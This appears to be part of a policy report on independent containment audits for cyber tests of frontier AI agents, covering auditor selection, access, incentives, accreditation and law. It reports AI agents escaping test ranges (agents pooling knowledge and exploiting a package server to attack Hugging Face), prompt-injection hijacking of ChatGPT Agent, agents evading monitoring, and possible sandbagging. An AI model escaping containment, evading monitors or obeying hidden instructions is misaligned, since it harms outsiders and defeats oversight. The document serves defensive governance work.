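The strongest practical objection is delay. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on a model before release. A panel that took a week to decide would more than double that time. Developers might respond by dropping outside tests, or by running the dangerous ones internally where no panel could see them. Either response would leave the public worse off than having no authorisation procedure.

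Most of this burden disappears if the procedure applies only to the top tier. In the cases that went wrong, Irregular's simulations were meant to be offline. Offline tests would need an up-to-date audit and a senior signature, which the firm could arrange before the model arrived. Irregular already plans to agree on each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, and to recheck its environments before every run. Records of those agreements and checks could serve as most of an application.

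Live tests take longer anyway. In the invented example, negotiating with the cloud provider and the identity company would take weeks, so a one-week decision is a small part of the wait. Testers could get the consents and the gateway audit before a model is ready, then ask the panel only whether the new model changes anything. A panel with a member on call might decide that in a day.

Sometimes, though, a developer is three days from release and has a question that only a live test could answer. A rule that always defers the application to the next month pushes the developer to release without the answer. The better response is to release with the stricter safeguard in place, as if the test had gone badly, and relax it later if the result justifies that. The developer will lose some customers, but it can still choose between releasing quickly and waiting to release a less restricted product.

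Accidents also cause delay. UK AISI's highest-risk cyber tests stopped for about nine weeks after July, as long as nine one-week reviews. If one live test in nine would otherwise lead to a pause like that, and the reviews prevented it, they would add no delay overall. Nobody knows the true frequency, and reviews would miss some of the tests that lead to accidents. But this calculation includes only the testers' time, not the effects on the people the agents tried to deceive.

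## Who could carry out the audits?

A containment auditor needs ordinary hacking skills and an understanding of how AI agents behave. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of why both are needed. In July 2025, the American institute CAISI looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two new flaws, but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

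A conventional security tester could easily have listed those flaws as harmless, and a specialist in model behaviour might never have found them. The July 2026 OpenAI escape similarly combined an ordinary security problem (a flaw in a package server) with an unusual one (hundreds of agents pooling what they knew).

### Four groups of candidates

The government institutes don't sell models, and they can call on their countries' cyber security agencies. UK AISI also has long experience. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, counts 30 models that the institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. But UK AISI also runs cyber ranges, two of which were in use during the July incident, so it needs an outside auditor as much as any developer does.

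CAISI is closer to national policy. Hurel and colleagues note that its mandate shifted towards national security in 2025 and now includes looking for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. This work is good experience for an auditor, but a foreign developer would hesitate to give such an agency administrator rights.

Among the non-profits, METR and Redwood Research have both practised attacking a developer's internal monitoring. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers supply models and tokens. However, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR also runs agents in its own test environments, which should be audited too. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan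 had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its evaluations, but such scans can miss cases, as Anthropic's first search of its own records did.

Commercial evaluators such as Irregular have first-hand experience with cyber ranges. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote a report for the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, and Irregular wrote a white paper with Anthropic on running models so that outsiders can't see the data or the weights. The firm's misconfigured environments don't disqualify it from auditing others, since its engineers now know what to look for. But developers are its customers, and it can't audit the ranges it supplies to them.

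Established security firms have the most experience with auditing, though they are the least familiar with AI agents. Some certify organisations against ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its security risks and normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, so it can't show that a particular range will contain a model this week. Penetration testers do work closer to what a containment audit requires. Some already work on AI. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings about the July attack, and SpecterOps helped UK AISI build Zero Energy.

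| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Access | Security | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, CAISSI | Strong on models and on cyber | Nothing to sell, but AISI runs similar tests and both answer to governments | Voluntary agreements | Support from national agencies, though AISI's own ranges failed in July | Busy testing models |
| METR, Redwood | Strong on agents and monitoring | Separate from developers, but dependent on them for access | Deep but brief, and negotiated each time | Small organisations holding valuable keys | A few specialists per project |
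| Irregular and similar firms | Strong on cyber ranges | Developers are customers | Routine, through contracts | Security specialists, with a serious failure of their own | Large for automated tests, unknown for audits |
| Certifiers and penetration testers | Strong on networks, weaker on agents | Used to formal rules on conflicts of interest | Routine in other industries, new to most AI developers | Used to holding clients' secrets | Largest, after training |

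The best team would probably pair a penetration-testing firm with an AI evaluator, provided neither built the environment or plans to run tests in it. The penetration testers would examine the network and shared services, and the evaluator would run the attacking agents. A government institute could then focus on the technical criteria and a few of the hardest audits.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

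The closest trial of such an audit ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities that could have let agents avoid monitoring or get past security restrictions.

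OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could still state that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers of the OpenAI pilot's summary have no such assurance, although METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

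OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. That would be a serious gap in a containment audit, because a fix can fail or break something else. A second visit of a few days to check the fixes would cost far less than the first, and the original contract should include one.

The evaluators assessed the monitoring as it existed on and before 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked. By October, OpenAI had changed the system the summary described, and an outsider couldn't tell how many of the findings still applied.

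The pilot still found a lot for about six weeks of one person's time. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's agent monitoring and security systems and also found several new vulnerabilities. Short audits are clearly worth doing, since such small teams succeeded at both companies. Their success also suggests that more remains to be found, so neither exercise could have supported a certificate. The OpenAI pilot also focused on monitoring, which is only one layer of containment.

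### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedding an evaluator could be much better for containment than a single visit. The evaluator could see changes to the test environments as they happened and come across warnings like those of early July without having to know which records to request.

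OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In comments quoted by ITPro, the company also linked this work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can see source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and talk to the engineers responsible.

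*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes assignments that differ a lot. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, about 17 times the staff time of the summer pilot. They will examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's alignment tests, and may return for about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

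None of these assignments involves testing whether a sandbox or a network block will hold. The closest is METR's planned second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Both organisations intend it to be broader than the pilot but have not yet agreed on its scope.

Apollo's publishing terms are better than the pilot's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

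This last restriction would hinder a containment audit less than it would hinder most investigations. If an engineer mentions that a server can reach the internet, the auditor can test the server and publish the result. The auditor would find it harder to confirm independently that a manager ignored a warning about that server.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, and there are limits on whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first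 phase and explains that it has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor is checking. A connection test gives the same result whether or not the tester can read Slack. But the warnings before the Hugging Face attack were in alerts and in decisions by on-call staff, and an evaluator limited to the agreed systems might never have heard of them. A containment auditor would not need most of an employee's access but would need the incident records, including informal ones.

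METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing the reviews on 20 October and 5 November. Reviewing a developer's account of its risks is useful, but it differs from working inside the company and checking its systems.

### The computers matter more than the weights

Outside evaluators and developers often argue about how much of a model to reveal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make this easier to discuss.

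At AL1, evaluators can query the model and read its output, and they get minimal information about it. At AL2, they get limited access to its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information. At AL3, they get full access, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which doesn't define "appropriate" precisely.

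The levels are for people measuring a model, so access to the model and information about it increase together. For a containment audit, AL1 access to the model is mostly enough, but the auditor needs very detailed information about the computers around it.

| Part of the audit | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Connection tests | Administrator rights on the machines in the range | The model |
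| Review of network paths | Configuration files, and traffic recorded from the running systems | The model |
| Attacks on a copy of the range | The strongest model due for testing, with safeguards off, through a remote connection | The weights |
| Drills and emergency stops | A harmless test program, and a manager who keeps the drill secret | The model |
| Incident history | Alerts, logs and conversations with engineers | Training data |

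Containment audits should be easier to agree on than AL3 evaluations because developers worry most about losing the weights. Developers already provide the necessary access to models. OpenAI gave outside assessors secure access to early versions of GPT-5, and their work included offensive cyber evaluations. METR had remote access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails.

There are exceptions. If the auditor suspects that the attacking agents are holding back, examining the model's internals might help to show it. The auditor may also want to test whether an agent could copy the weights out of the environment, but a dummy file of the same size would be enough for that.

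Access to the infrastructure also creates risks, partly because the weights are stored there. Hurel and colleagues distinguish six types of evaluator access, from querying the model to accessing the computing infrastructure, and rate seven risks for each: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. The last two look particularly important in a containment audit. A thief who stole an auditor's administrator credentials could get into the whole environment, and the account could stay active after the audit if nobody remembered to close it.

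Attacking a copy avoids much of this, because the copy contains no real weights or credentials. But the auditor still has to check that the real environment matches the copy. One of the developer's engineers could type the commands for that check while the auditor chose them and watched the results. This is slow, and a dishonest engineer could try to fake the output, but the auditor would have no login for anyone to steal.

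An auditor would need to adapt the RUSI framework somewhat before relying on its ratings. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and elsewhere, and Google supported the project. They considered closed models and non-government evaluators, so the framework doesn't cover an audit by UK AISI or a test of an open-weight model. But its principle of giving access only for a limited time, and only to what the task requires, applies to any auditor.

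### When the auditor is the way in

METR's experience in 2026 shows that the danger is real. In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to a developer's public models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

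The stolen key worked only for public models, and the developer had supplied the credits free of charge. But METR had the version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails for the evaluation it published in June, and three weeks' use of that version would have been far more valuable to a criminal. In February, METR (2026) described the several layers of controls that protect its access to models. Its staff must log in to a private network, and a proxy checks each request, so a stolen key should not be enough on its own. An auditor could also ask the developer to set a low spending limit on every key and cancel the key when the audit ends.

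A containment auditor would also hold a list of ways out of the environment, which would be worth stealing and dangerous until the developer had fixed the flaws. The OpenAI pilot's rule that devices stay on the premises is sensible for such material. The auditor could keep a digital fingerprint of the full report and use it to check whether anybody had later altered the developer's copy. Nobody could learn about the flaws from the fingerprint.

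The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry about evaluators' staff taking proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but note that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass on know-how.

Some of that transfer is desirable in containment audits. An auditor who had seen agents escape through a package server at OpenAI should check for the same escape route at Google, and a confidentiality agreement that prevented this would make everyone less safe. The agreement could protect designs, code and unreleased models but let auditors use what they have learned about general types of failure. There will be disputes about whether something is a general type of failure or part of a protected design, particularly if only one company uses the design.

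To reduce the risk of leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that other industries already use, including staff screening, temporary accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms, and escorts. But escorts can weaken an audit in ways the developer may not notice. Engineers may speak less freely about a colleague's mistake with a manager in the room, and auditors can't run a surprise drill if everyone sees them coming. A developer could choose an escort from outside the team under audit, and tell only that person and one senior manager about the drills.

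Technical protections can help keep the model secret from an auditor, but they can't do much to hide the network. In the confidential computing that Irregular and Anthropic describe, a protected part of the hardware runs the model and keeps the data and weights invisible to everyone outside. An auditor could use an unreleased model this way without being able to copy it. But the auditor has to examine the surrounding machines closely, so hiding those would defeat the purpose of the audit.

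### People and money

The audits might need 26 people, though this is a rough estimate because nobody has published a figure. It assumes that 15 organisations each have three environments for high-risk cyber tests, which makes 45. The OpenAI pilot took about six person-weeks and mostly covered monitoring, so a full audit might take 18. If new models require another round of attacks on each environment four times a year, at two person-weeks per round, the total is 1,170 person-weeks a year, or 26 people working 45 weeks each.

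All those inputs are guesses, and doubling several would make the total much larger. Even so, the work needs dozens of people rather than thousands. These people are hard to hire because developers pay very well for the same skills, and the government institutes and non-profits need them for their own tests. Training penetration testers to run AI agents looks like the quickest way to get more people with these skills, because many people already know how to attack a network.

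Computing costs vary more than staff costs. At the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 50 agents attacking a copy for five days would cost about $65,000. Running 1,200 agents for a week, a group as large as the one at OpenAI in July, would cost about $2.2 million. If a specialist costs $10,000 a week, an audit with 18 person-weeks of work and the smaller attack would cost $245,000.

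That is trivial for OpenAI but could be more than a small evaluator spends on an entire project. METR could probably afford it, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A university group with one cyber range probably couldn't, and might stop testing or quietly continue without an audit. Developers already supply tokens to evaluators, so they could also supply the tokens for the attacks in an audit.

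Small evaluators could also share a range that an auditor has already examined, so that only their own additions would need checking. But sharing also spreads mistakes, as when Irregular's environments let models from several developers reach the internet. A shared range would therefore need more frequent audits than a private one, and a way to tell all its users about a fault immediately.

Developers' engineers also have limited time. They must explain the systems, prepare the copy and set up the auditors' accounts, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers appoint one person to coordinate, and that both sides spend less time negotiating by following common standards such as AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. They also found that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A containment auditor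 who had done the rest of the work beforehand would need that last week only for the attacks.

### Auditors from another country

Governments can also decide which auditors get access to models. The US government reportedly kept UK AISI from accessing new American models until October 2026. During that time, a British auditor could still have checked an American developer's settings, network paths and emergency stop, but could have used only an older model to attack the environment.

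The auditor could have asked CAISSI to run the attacks with the new model, follow the auditor's plan and return the logs. The two institutes have already worked together on Kimi K3. But the auditor would then have relied on another country's agency for the part of the audit that is hardest to check.

Even if access to models were restored, foreign auditors might not be allowed to inspect the infrastructure. A government that hesitates to let an ally query a new model remotely may be even more reluctant to let that ally's staff log in to the computers that train it. Countries could avoid this problem by using local auditors and accepting one another's audits, as European authorities do with tests of banks. They would first have to agree on the criteria and on how strong the attacking model must be, or developers could choose the easiest audit.

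This restriction doesn't apply to models with public weights, such as the Chinese Kimi K3, because the audit would cover the tester's own environment. A British auditor could therefore examine a British test of a Chinese model without asking China or the United States for access.

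## Who would check the auditors, and what would make an audit binding?

A developer that hires its own containment auditor can choose not to rehire them. An open path to the internet takes the client time and money to fix, perhaps just before a release, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to search less thoroughly or to word the finding mildly. This can affect the audit even if the auditor never lies, because much of a containment audit depends on judgement, such as how long the attacking agents should run before the auditor concludes that a barrier held.

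Refusing fees solves only part of the problem. METR takes no fees, but its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access, and a developer that disliked one report could give them less access for the next. There is no public evidence that an AI evaluator has falsified a finding for a client, but auditors in another industry did so routinely, and an experiment measured how much improving their incentives helped.

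### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the experiment each chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

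*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system barely worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the state regulator to study 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under a new audit system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats.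 The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. The effect also held within audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so it was not just a result of more honest firms joining the new system. Plants audited under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

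Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business. The experiment covered one kind of audit in one state for two years, but it is still evidence against relying on certification and rotation, because Gujarat already had both.

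### A field with very few auditors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment. Containment auditing might have a handful, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Suppose six could audit a cyber range. For any one range, one of them may have built it, another may run tests there, and another may have advised the developer on its monitoring. Choosing randomly among the remaining three is still worthwhile, because the developer can't pick the most lenient or drop the one that found something last year, but all three may miss the same problems.

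Central payment would be easier to copy. Developers and evaluators could pay into a fund according to how many high-risk environments they run, and the fund would hire the auditors. At the earlier rough estimate of 1,170 person-weeks a year and $10,000 a week, staff would cost about $11.7 million a year, and computing would be extra.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar separation for the US government's assessments of models' cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they rely on government money rather than developers', which would be a weakness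 if they had to audit a government test.

Repeat checks would need more adaptation. A college could measure a chimney ten days after the auditor and expect a comparable reading, but a cyber range may have a different configuration by then, so the tester would have to keep an exact copy. Repeat checks would also be too few to distinguish carelessness from bad luck if there were 45 high-risk environments and six auditors. Checking 20% of the environments each year would mean nine checks, or one or two per auditor.

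Planted faults would provide more information. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The fund's staff could hide ten faults in a disposable copy of a range, such as an open DNS route or a working password, and count how many the auditor finds. An auditor who normally finds half of such faults has about a 1% chance of finding nine or more. Auditors would gradually learn what kinds of fault to expect, so the staff would need to keep inventing new ones, preferably based on recent escapes.

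### How accreditation works

An accreditation body checks that an auditor is competent and impartial. The international standard ISO/IEC 17020 covers bodies that inspect a particular thing and judge its condition. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, usually for a longer period and with follow-up checks. A containment audit of one range in one configuration is closer to an inspection than to a certification.

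A firm seeking accreditation would first define the work it wants to do, such as "inspection of offline cyber ranges". It would send the accreditation body its methods, staff qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules. Assessors would check these documents, visit the firm and watch its inspectors on a real job. People who took no part in the assessment would then decide whether to accredit the firm. The accreditation body would return at regular intervals, and could suspend, narrow or withdraw the accreditation.

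In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses bodies that carry out audits. It follows ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, and its counterparts in other countries review whether it does so properly.

The 2012 edition of the inspection standard also classifies inspectors by independence. An inspector in the most independent class, Type A, has no part in designing, supplying or using the things it inspects. Neither Irregular nor UK AISI could qualify as Type A for its own ranges.

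On the traditional route through FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for government use, a cloud provider hires an assessor accredited under the inspection standard. The assessor tests the provider's security, including by trying to break in, and a federal agency uses the report to decide whether to authorise the service. Containment audits would also benefit from separating the assessor from the decision-maker. But the provider chooses and pays the assessor, which creates the incentive for leniency that the Gujarat experiment removed. Accreditation probably catches incompetent assessors more reliably than lenient ones.

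Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a British scheme in which UK AISI would help set requirements for AI assurance firms and UKAS would certify those that met them. That could work for containment, and one of the certified firms could then audit AISI's own ranges. Someone would first have to write the technical requirements, and UKAS would need assessors who could tell when an auditor was running its attacking agents badly. Bodies that accredit laboratories often require them to analyse identical samples so that their results can be compared. Containment auditors could be compared in the same way if each tested a copy of the same range with hidden faults.

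### Which laws reach a test before release?

Several laws and agreements now mention outside auditors, but none clearly requires an audit of a cyber test's containment before the test starts.

| Rule | Outside audit | Does it reach containment during tests? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary | Only controls that another state law requires |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Partly, through the developer's own safety framework |
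| New York, RAISE Act | None | Partly, but no outsider has to check |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Outside evaluations and security reviews | Unclear |
| White House accord | Promised by the signatories | Only if a company includes it |
| UK proposals for statutory testing | None so far | No, they concern tests of the model |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may sell a "covered" audit in California.

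Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the conditions for registered auditors. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the final law forbids this only while the person is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could accept a job with the client as soon as their work on the audit ends.

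A covered audit examines controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law's threshold for catastrophe is similar to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and the known harm from the 2026 cyber tests was far below it. A firm that inspected a cyber range against a purely technical standard might not be conducting a covered audit, in which case it wouldn't have to register or follow the independence rules.

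An earlier version of SB 813 would have fitted such inspections better because its definition included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on 24 August removed the plan for the state to develop such standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the change but still considered the rest of the bill premature.

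SB 813 lets the verification organisation take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The organisation could still have an incentive to please the company so that it is hired again. The law also doesn't require the state to repeat any of the auditors' tests, though the agency could add this to its criteria.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September could bring California's rules closer to covering containment. Mondaq reports that it moved the main deadlines forward to 2027. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier developers and on extending incident reports to cases where a developer loses control of a model.

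Illinois has gone further with an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the audits begin a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the audits apply to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act. The developer must also assess catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send summaries to the state, normally every three months.

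An Illinois auditor could therefore ask about a sandbox, particularly if the developer's framework mentions it. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act closely tracks California's definitions and thresholds, so an attack on one website would probably be too small to count. The developer also hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

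If these audits had existed in July 2026, they would have caught at most one of the three kinds of failure. They would have covered OpenAI, a large developer, but a yearly audit could easily have come too early to find the warnings there. They would not have covered Irregular, which is an evaluator rather than a frontier developer, or UK AISI, which is part of a foreign government. A containment law would have to apply to whoever runs the test environment as well as to the company that trained the model.

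New York's RAISE Act imposes many of the same duties, including a safety framework and incident reports, but it does not require an independent audit, according to Cooley.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against cyberattacks. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. *LawAI Research Notes II* reports that the code steers them to report the results of independent external evaluations and security reviews. But an evaluation examines the model, and a security review may focus on keeping thieves out, so a provider could have both without anyone checking whether an agent can get out of a cyber range.

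The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It defines those as tests of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an exercise in attacking networks. But the European Commission considers that the duties for general-purpose models apply throughout the life cycle, from the start of the main training run. It is therefore open to argument whether those duties apply to a cyber test months before release.

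Under the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the federal approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. A company that publicly promised a particular audit and never had one might face a claim that it had deceived its customers, but such a claim would be hard to base on a general promise of outside auditing.

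British politicians are debating whether developers should have to submit models for testing before release, rather than whether the test environments should be audited. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. A legal duty would protect UK AISI from another loss of access like the one this autumn, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at 17 days. But it would also increase the number of dangerous tests without making any of them safer. If Parliament legislates, the same bill should require an audit of the test environment.

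### What a contract could do now

Even without a law, a developer can refuse to supply a model without its classifiers unless the evaluator has a current containment audit. Its contract with the evaluator could also let an outside body choose the auditor, require the report to go to both parties, and prohibit further tests once the audit lapses.

A commentary in SC Media argues that AI testing contracts cover the individual engagement but neglect the infrastructure it runs on. A client may have a right to be told if a test exposes its own data, but not if the evaluator finds a fault in a shared environment during another client's test. The commentary proposes that clients get a dated record of every run, notice of any serious defect in infrastructure their runs used, and the right to have the evaluator check whether a newly discovered defect affected old runs.

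The table shows an invented record for one run. It follows SC Media's list, with the addition of the person who approved the run.

| Field | Entry | What it could settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Environment version | Range build 212 | Whether the run used a build that turned out to be faulty |
| Network access | None; web and DNS tests failed at 09:14, as intended | Whether the agent could reach the internet |
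| Targets | 40 machines; company names last checked that morning | Whether a name matched a real business |
| Model and safeguards | Unreleased model, cyber classifier off | Whether the run stayed within its approval |
| Shared services | Package server 3, used by two other clients | Who else needs a warning |
| Approver | A named senior leader, with reasons | Who accepted the risk |
| Evidence | Transcripts and network log, kept for two years | What investigators can reconstruct |

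The network entry has to come from a measurement, because if Irregular had copied it from the test plan, its records would have listed the connected runs as offline. With measured entries, a search for runs that had internet access would have been quick, and Anthropic's first review would probably not have missed a set of them. The evaluator must also keep the evidence for longer than incidents take to come to light, which in 2026 was up to seven months.

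Confidentiality is a fairly weak objection to this, because the evaluator can tell a client that build 212 was faulty and that 30 of the client's runs used it without revealing whose test exposed the fault.

More seriously, contracts mainly protect the people who sign them, and the owner of a website that a model attacks has usually signed nothing. In England, a contract can give enforceable rights to outsiders if it identifies them, even if only as a class. The parties could therefore promise prompt notice to "anyone whose system the model reaches", though they would have to volunteer this. Contracts also do little when a developer tests its own model in its own environment, or when an evaluator downloads a model with public weights.

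### What happens after a bad audit

Honest reports mattered to the plants in Gujarat because their regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and a containment report also needs to have consequences.

The easiest check on auditors is to publish their findings. Under the Illinois act, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and give the report to the state. The summary of the OpenAI pilot took much longer to appear. Some redaction is reasonable, because engineers may still be fixing a flaw after 30 days. But Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. A company that follows this advice may prefer an auditor who writes less down. To prevent this, the law could require reports to list at least every failed test and every unfinished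 repair.

Suspending the tests is more direct, because it removes the danger while staff repair the environment. A developer can do this by withdrawing the model, as long as the evaluator can't run it independently. Suspension also stops evaluators from learning what the model can do, so it should cover only the tests that depend on the failed control. For example, a faulty internet gateway shouldn't stop tests on a range that has no gateway.

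Withdrawing accreditation punishes the auditor, but it can also leave the auditor's clients without a valid audit. In Gujarat, when an auditor lost its certification for false reporting, its reports on other plants could become void too. If three auditors shared 45 environments equally, voiding one auditor's reports would leave 15 environments without a valid audit, and the other two auditors would struggle to take them on. An accreditation body would hesitate to do that, so it needs milder options, such as suspending an auditor from one kind of work or making it pay for someone else to repeat its audits. California's grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity, and they would suit containment auditors because these auditors hold administrator passwords.

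A fine for skipping a containment audit might be too small to deter developers. Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI* reports that the state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation. If the fine for skipping a containment audit were the same, a developer that cared only about money would skip the audit, estimated earlier at $245,000, when the chance of a fine was below about 8%. A delayed release could cost far more than either sum, so even a certain fine might not deter a developer in a hurry. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers the test.

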